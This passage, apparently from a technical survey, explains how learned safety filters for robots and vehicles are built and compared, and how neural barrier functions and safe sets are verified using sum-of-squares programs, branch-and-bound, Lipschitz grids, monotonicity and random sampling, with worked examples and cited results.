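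Suppose one cell contains 40 safe transitions and no hazards, another contains 50 safe transitions and one hazard, and a third contains 10 safe transitions and nine hazards. Of the 100 safe transitions, 60 share a cell with a hazard, so the overlap is 0.6.

This overlap is also the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter can refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard. The filter must refuse every cell that contains a hazard, including the safe transitions in it, and it reaches the minimum if it refuses no other cells. Because a single hazard can make a whole cell unusable, as in the cell with 50 safe transitions, the overlap depends on cell size and the amount of data.

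The researchers used this measure to compare three existing designs:

- **Planner latent:** The world model learns without safety labels, and a classifier learns to predict safety from its latent.
- **Jointly trained latent:** The world model learns to predict the safety labels as well as the next latent.
- **Separate safety latent:** The world model stays as it is, and a second encoder learns from the safety labels alone.

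In the test, a planner steered a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze. The encoders received the ball's position and velocity as numbers, but a randomly placed block appeared only in the images. If the filter refused an action, the ball braked. An action counted as hazardous if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or the braking after it. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions, and conformal calibration set each filter to accept at most 2 per cent of hazardous actions on average.

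| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending at a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Episodes ending at the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

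Without a filter, the ball also reached 72 per cent of the goals, but 37 per cent of the episodes ended at a wall and 11 per cent at the block. The filter using the separate safety latent therefore prevented most collisions without reducing the share of goals reached. It allowed more wall contacts than the filters using the other two latents, perhaps partly because those filters so often stopped the ball before it got far.

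The planner latent contained almost no information about the block. Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner latent gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, while the filter on the separate safety latent judged both correctly in 86 per cent of pairs. The problem was not apparent from the calibrated miss rate, because the planner latent's filter missed only 1.8 per cent of all hazards, even though it missed 15.3 per cent of those that the block caused.

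The overlap doesn't directly predict how many safe actions a filter refuses. The filter on the planner latent refused 30 per cent of them, not 96, because the filters in the table use trained classifiers, which can distinguish transitions within a cell. Missing information can't explain the whole difference between the planner latent and the separate safety latent. When the same classifier received the exact state, including the block's position, it still refused 25.9 per cent of safe actions, compared with 16.1 per cent for the safety latent. The safety latent's encoder seems to preserve the relevant facts and make them easier to use.

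The separate safety latent still had by far the lowest overlap when there were half or twice as many groups of latents. But all the results come from one simulated environment and one world model, with a single training run for each of the other two latents. The calibration also used random actions, so its 2 per cent limit doesn't apply to the actions the planner chose.

Tabbara and colleagues provide some support from other simulations. They found that fine-tuning a pretrained image encoder together with the safety filter substantially reduced collisions. But fine-tuning changed the encoder's latents, which then no longer matched the world model, so the filter could not use the model's predictions. Using a separate encoder avoids this problem.

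An encoder cannot recover information the camera did not record, but another sensor may provide it. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026), a walking robot had the fewest collisions when its filter combined camera images with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light.

### Choosing the constraint at run time

A latent safety filter normally has one fixed failure set. A robot that must keep objects off the left side of a table today and off the right side tomorrow would need two separately trained filters. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the failure set with an example image, such as a photograph of objects in the forbidden place.

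The filter treats a state as failed if its latent is too similar to an example image's latent. Similarity between the world model's own latents was a poor guide, so a small extra network learns from labelled pairs of images to make similarity reflect the distance between objects. Conformal calibration sets the threshold for "too similar". Training uses random recorded images as constraints, so the value function learns to handle many different failure sets.

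In a car simulation, AnySafe's safety policy avoided failure from 92.4 per cent of the safe starting states, about the same as a filter with one fixed constraint (90.8 per cent). Without the extra network, it avoided failure from 83.6 per cent. On a real robot arm that swept sweets across a table, AnySafe recognised a forbidden region that two fixed filters both missed, which lay between the filters' own regions.

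The calibration covers only the similarity measure. Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to the value function and assume that its errors are small. The method also works only for constraint images like those in the world model's training data, and it needs many labels of object positions.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, replace the example image with a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". A pre-trained model converts the images, the sentence and the robot's position into one latent, and a single value function covers all the constraints. The table shows the results of 50 simulated scenes per task:

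| Task | Measure | No filter | Language filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block past obstacles | collisions | 76% | 46% |
| | task success | 100% | 40% |
| Wiping a table | collisions | 84% | 72% |
| | dirt removed | 62% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks in order | correct blocks grasped | 0% | 80% |
| | stack completed | 0% | 52% |

The filter partly follows the instructions, but it is far from safe around obstacles. Poor vision explains only part of this. On the first task, a version given the exact positions of all objects completed the task more often but also collided in 46 per cent of the scenes.

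The filter transferred unevenly to new objects. When the stacking task used new colours, the filter still guided the arm to the correct blocks in 82 per cent of runs. In a separate test, the arm headed straight for an obstacle named in the instruction. It hit familiar obstacles in 26 per cent of runs and unfamiliar ones in 52 per cent.

Training such a filter for any sentence also requires a program that can recognise when the robot has violated that sentence. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai asked eleven vision-language models, which answer questions about images, whether a robot had disturbed a named object. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was the most accurate overall, but it recognised only 56.4 per cent of the failures, compared with 95.2 per cent of the harmless images. The researchers instead trained their filters with exact distances from the simulator, which are not available on a real robot.

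## How is a learned safe set checked?

Researchers tested most learned filters by running them and counting failures, but such a count covers only the situations that came up in the runs. To check the safe set itself, an engineer has to show two things about the learned function h, which is nonnegative exactly on that set:

- h is negative at every state in the failure set.
- At every state with h(x) ≥ 0, some permitted control input u satisfies dh/dt ≥ −κh(x).

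The second requirement is the control barrier condition. If both hold, the set contains no doomed states, though it may leave out recoverable ones.

For the braking car with a = 5 m/s², the formula h = d − v²/(2a) rearranges to d = h + v²/10, so d can't be negative where h ≥ 0. Full braking keeps h constant, which satisfies the barrier condition. A neural network has thousands of weights and can't be rearranged by hand like this, so a program has to check it.

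A failed check shows that the function is invalid, but the state where it fails may still be recoverable. For example, the flawed barrier h = d − v required more braking than the car could deliver, even in states where the car could still stop.

### Sums of squares

A sum of squares can never be negative. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a polynomial p is nonnegative wherever another polynomial g is. It is enough to find two polynomials s₀ and s₁, both sums of squares, such that

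p = s₀ + s₁ · g.

Where g ≥ 0, every term on the right is nonnegative. The car's identity has this form, with p = d, g = h, s₀ = v²/10 and s₁ = 1.

A *sum-of-squares program* searches for the coefficients of s₀ and s₁, and often those of the barrier too, by solving a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that has efficient solution methods. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* that the dynamics, control inputs and barrier generally have to be polynomials, and that somebody has to choose which terms the barrier may contain. This choice matters even for small systems. Researchers have reported that one standard test system with two state variables has no barrier of this kind with a degree below 6.

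The problem also grows with the number of variables. To write a polynomial of degree 6 as a sum of squares, the program fills in a matrix with 10 rows for two variables and 165 rows for eight. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues timed the sum-of-squares tool PRoTECT on three linear systems in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026). It took 0.8 seconds for four variables, 7.7 for six and 68 for eight. It could not handle any of the five test systems with nonpolynomial dynamics. Such tools work with rounded numbers, so a candidate barrier also needs a separate formal check before it counts as proved.

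### Solvers and branch-and-bound

One way to check a neural network is with a *satisfiability solver*, a program that decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a formula. The formula describes a violation, such as a state with h ≥ 0 at which no permitted control meets the barrier condition. If the solver proves that no violation exists, the set is safe in the model. The solver is slow for all but small networks because it works with the exact nonlinear formula.

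*Branch-and-bound* methods use cheaper estimates and refine them only where necessary. Take the candidate h = d − v again, with κ = 1. Under full braking, the barrier condition for a moving car becomes

d − 2v + 5 ≥ 0.

For distances from 5 to 10 metres and speeds up to 10 m/s, the left side lies between −10 and 15. This range is too wide to tell whether the region passes, so the program splits the region by speed. Up to 5 m/s, the left side is at least 0, so that half passes. Above 5 m/s, it lies between −10 and 5, so the program splits again. After a few more splits, it reaches a small region with distances from 9.4 to 10 metres and speeds from 8.8 to 9.4 m/s. Throughout this region, h is nonnegative and the left side is negative, so every state in it is a counterexample.

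A neural network is harder to check because the barrier condition contains its derivatives as well as its output. Vertovec and colleagues bound both with linear functions, layer by layer, and combine these with similar bounds on the dynamics. The control input adds little difficulty because, in the systems they consider, dh/dt depends linearly on each control, so the best choice is always at one end of its range. Their regions are triangles, or the equivalent in higher dimensions, and they split them mostly where h or the left side of the condition is close to zero.

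They verified six networks completely. For two of them, their method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with about 11 and 30 minutes for the solver dReal, and for two others dReal ran out of time. The slowest check took 36 minutes and used about 3 million regions. The largest system was a cart and pole with four state variables. Its failure set depended only on the cart's position, so the proof doesn't show that the pole stays up. Wei and colleagues used a similar splitting method to certify their Lyapunov functions.

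ReLU networks can be checked exactly because the functions they compute are made of flat pieces. *SEEV* (2024) lists the relevant pieces, checks each one, and then checks the hinges, where pieces meet and the slope changes abruptly.

A failed check can still be useful. In *Failing with Grace* (Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos, 2021), a program divides a robot's states into cells and computes where the controller could take the robot from each cell. The overlap between these reachable states and the forbidden states gives an upper bound on how bad a violation can be, and retraining the controller then reduces the overlap. As in the other methods, the program mainly splits cells near the boundary, since coarse estimates are good enough elsewhere.

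### Training on counterexamples

A counterexample shows where the network needs correcting, so many tools add each one to the training data and retrain the network until a verifier proves that none are left. Ledesma Martin and Pauli used the same kind of loop for Lyapunov functions.

The loop may never end, because correcting the network at one state can create a violation at another. Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested FOSSIL, a tool built on the loop, on systems without a control input. For such systems, engineers use a *barrier certificate*, a function that defines a boundary between the permitted starting states and the unsafe ones, which no trajectory can cross toward the unsafe side. On a linear system with eight variables, FOSSIL needed 17 rounds and 48 seconds on average, and it succeeded in eight of ten runs.

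Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine training and verification. Their program passes whole sets of states through the network, rather than single states, and computes an interval that is sure to contain every output. The training penalty depends on the worst end of that interval. Once the penalty reaches zero, the conditions hold for every state in the sets, so no separate verification is necessary. The hardest condition concerns the boundary, where the function equals zero, because the boundary moves whenever the network changes. The program therefore encloses the boundary again in each training step by splitting the state space and discarding the parts that can't contain it.

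The method solved all 13 test systems in all ten runs, including one with nine variables, and took one second on the eight-variable system. It is sometimes slower than FOSSIL, taking 19 seconds rather than 0.1 on a two-variable system with an exponential term. Success also depends on the choice of network. A single-layer network never succeeded on that two-variable system, whatever the other settings.

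### Grids and Lipschitz bounds

The grid check that Berkenkamp and colleagues used for a Lyapunov function also works for a barrier. Let c(x) be the amount by which the best permitted control satisfies the barrier condition at x. Suppose that c changes by at most L per unit of distance (a *Lipschitz bound*) and that every state in the set lies within a distance r of a tested state. If

c ≥ L · r at every tested state,

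then c can't fall below zero anywhere in between.

The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does for grids of the safety value function. If every variable ranges from 0 to 1, a spacing of 0.01 needs 10⁴ points in two dimensions and 10¹² in six. At a million tests per second, checking them takes a hundredth of a second in two dimensions and nearly 12 days in six. The required margin also grows, because the centre of a cell is further from its corners in higher dimensions. With L = 10, c has to be at least 0.07 at the grid points in two dimensions and 0.12 in six.

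Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, apply this idea to recorded data, without a model of the dynamics. Each record consists of a state, a control input and the next state. The recorded states become the corners of triangles, and h is linear on each triangle. An optimisation program then chooses the values of h at the corners so that, at every corner x of a triangle with next state x′,

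h(x′) > q · h(x) + b · L · s.

Here L bounds how strongly the next state can vary with the current state and control, b bounds the slope of h, and s is the triangle's size. The program chooses a number q ≥ 0 for each triangle.

This is also enough for the states inside the triangle. Any such state is at most s from each corner, so a suitable mixture of the corners' control inputs keeps its next state within L · s of each corner's next state. Over that distance, h can drop by at most b · L · s, which the extra term covers. A state with h ≥ 0 therefore leads to another state with h ≥ 0.

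The extra term depends on the size of each triangle, so triangles can be large where the condition holds easily, whereas a uniform grid must be equally fine everywhere. The experiments do not yet show that varying the triangle size saves data. On one linear system, Strong and colleagues used 441 transitions on a uniform grid and 453 when the program chose where to add points. A nonlinear system took 10,201 transitions. A linear system with a control input took 441 states with 21 inputs each, and the learned set came close to the largest possible one. All the systems had two state variables.

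The extra term also requires the system to move strictly inwards from the boundary of the set, so no safe set for the braking car can meet the condition. Any such set includes states in which the car has stopped, and a car stopped on the edge stays there because it has no reverse gear. The guarantee also depends on a correct value of L. Strong and colleagues mention methods for estimating L from data, but the steepest change between recorded points is only a lower limit on the true value.

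### The largest verified systems

By 2026, published proofs for neural barriers and Lyapunov functions that used these general methods had covered systems with up to eight or nine state variables. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) verified a system with 13,659 state variables, but only by relying on a special property of the dynamics.

In a *monotone* system, increasing any variable of the present state can't decrease any variable of the next one. Raising any variable of a failed state must also give another failed state. Traffic is an example, since more cars now mean at least as many later, and congestion begins above some density. The braking car qualifies too, if "larger" means closer to the wall and faster. If a car brakes in time from 12 metres and 10 m/s, the same braking also works for every car that is further away and no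 faster.

A program therefore has to simulate only the corners of a box of states to check the whole box. It checks that if the best corner is in the safe set, the next state from the worst corner is too. Every other state in the box then leads to a next state that is no worse than that one. Alavi and colleagues proved that whenever such a system is safe, a monotone barrier exists, so they could restrict the search to networks that are monotone by construction.

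The largest test, on a network of oscillators connected like a power grid, took 13,666 simulated transitions and 13 minutes. A motorway model with 1,000 variables took 151,001 transitions and nine minutes. Alavi and colleagues calculate that a method based on Lipschitz bounds would need at least 2ⁿ samples for n variables, which is infeasible for systems this large.

Monotonicity is much rarer in robotics. Once the car can steer, its headings can no longer be ordered so that one is always worse than another. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system fits into a larger monotone one that separates the helpful and harmful influences between variables. But the separation can discard information about how those influences cancel, and the certified set may then be very small.

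### Proof by random sampling

If a small share of errors is acceptable, the number of tests no longer depends on the number of variables. Suppose that a share ε or more of the states in a learned set violate the requirement. The chance that N independent random states all pass is then at most (1 − ε)^N. To push this chance down to β, the engineer needs

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, this gives 13,809 states. If all of them pass, the violating share is below 0.1 per cent with 99.9999 per cent confidence, however many variables the system has. Lowering β to 10⁻¹² only doubles the number of states, whereas lowering ε to 0.0001 raises it to about 138,000.

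*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) uses such bounds to correct the value functions that DeepReach learns. The method draws a random state that the network classifies as safe, simulates the learned policy from there until the time horizon, and records whether the system fails. A failure doesn't prove that every policy would fail from that state, so the test is stricter than necessary.

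The simplest correction is to raise the threshold. Instead of accepting every state with a learned value above 0, the engineer accepts only those above some δ, chosen so that no sampled state fails. A single badly misjudged state can then force δ up and shrink the whole set. Lin and Bansal therefore allow k failures among the N samples and choose ε so that

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β,

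where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. With k = 0, this is the simple rule again. They also proved that conformal calibration leads to the same bound.

On the problem of three vehicles avoiding each other, which has nine state variables, tolerating some failures raised the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81. It also raised the limit on the unsafe share from 0.001 to 0.026 per cent. The set is about 45 per cent larger, but the permitted share of errors is 26 times as high, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a collision would do. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one also makes it more likely that a set passes the check by luck. Lin and Bansal used β = 10⁻¹⁶, which is small enough to keep that risk negligible over thousands of attempts.

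They then improved the value function itself by retraining the network on the simulated outcomes. Errors that made a state look too dangerous counted only a thousandth as much as errors that made it look too safe. The table shows the certified volume when at most 0.01 per cent of the set may be unsafe:

| Task | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three vehicles avoiding each other | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
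| Landing a rocket | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Landing a rocket between no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

In the last task, the original network was so inaccurate that no threshold gave a usable set. The simulations did not include worst-case disturbances, which Lin and Bansal leave to future work.

### What each guarantee leaves out

| Method | Main assumption | Largest system tested | Strength of the claim |
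|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-squares program (PRoTECT) | polynomial dynamics and barrier | 8 variables, no control input | every state in the model |
| Solver with counterexamples (FOSSIL) | known dynamics | 9 variables, no control input | every state in the model |
| Set-based training (Kranzlmüller and colleagues) | known dynamics | 9 variables, no control input | every state in the model |
| Branch-and-bound (Vertovec and colleagues) | known dynamics | 4 variables, with control | every state in the model |
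| Triangles with a Lipschitz bound (Strong and colleagues) | correct bound, recorded transitions | 2 variables, with control | every state, if the bound is right |
| Corner checks (Alavi and colleagues) | monotone dynamics, simulator | 13,659 variables, with control | every state in the simulator |
| Random sampling (Lin and Bansal) | simulator, independent samples | 9 variables, with control | all but a share ε of the sampled set, with confidence 1 − β |

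A proof over all states holds only for the model, so a boundary proved for dry roads is wrong on wet ones. Proofs in continuous time also assume that the controller can change its command at any instant. If it acts only every tenth of a second, a car coasting at 10 m/s may travel a metre past the boundary before the next command.

Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, account for the difference between the learned model and the real machine. They train a neural network to predict the motion, measure its errors on held-out recorded transitions, and derive a limit on the error in each state variable. The reachability calculation then lets an opponent add any error within these limits, as in a pursuit game. If the controller could reach an unsafe state under such errors, a second calculation finds the starting states from which it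 can't. The error limits apply only to the kinds of situations recorded, so limits derived from data on dry roads can't be relied on for wet ones.

Checking every state in advance may be impossible for a vehicle in traffic. In *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski (2024) notes that an engineer would have to list every traffic situation that could occur and repeat the check after every change to the policy. She recommends checking the available actions during the drive, for the present state only, as predictive shields do. This check still requires a model. Engineers can fit a model of their own vehicle to recorded trajectories, but the future movements of other drivers are much less certain.

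Sampling bounds have a different weakness, because they hold only for the distribution the samples came from. Suppose again that the learned boundary for the car at 10 m/s is 9.6 metres instead of 10, and an engineer tests distances spread evenly from 9.6 to 409.6 metres. Only 0.1 per cent of these states are doomed, so the set would pass a test that tolerates 0.2 per cent. But if the driver keeps coasting, a filter that switches at the last moment lets the car continue to 9.6 metres, and it crashes every time. A filter can hold a system at the boundary of its safe set, where errors in the learned function matter most. The false-safe rates in Vamsi and colleagues' racing study have the same limitation, since they describe the sampled test states.

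Sampling whole runs with the filter on avoids this mismatch. If 13,809 independent runs end without a failure, fewer than one run in a thousand fails, with the same confidence as before. States from a single run don't count as separate samples, because each one depends on the one before. The result holds only for the policy that produced the runs. A new policy may reach a different part of the boundary, so the engineer has to collect a new set of runs.
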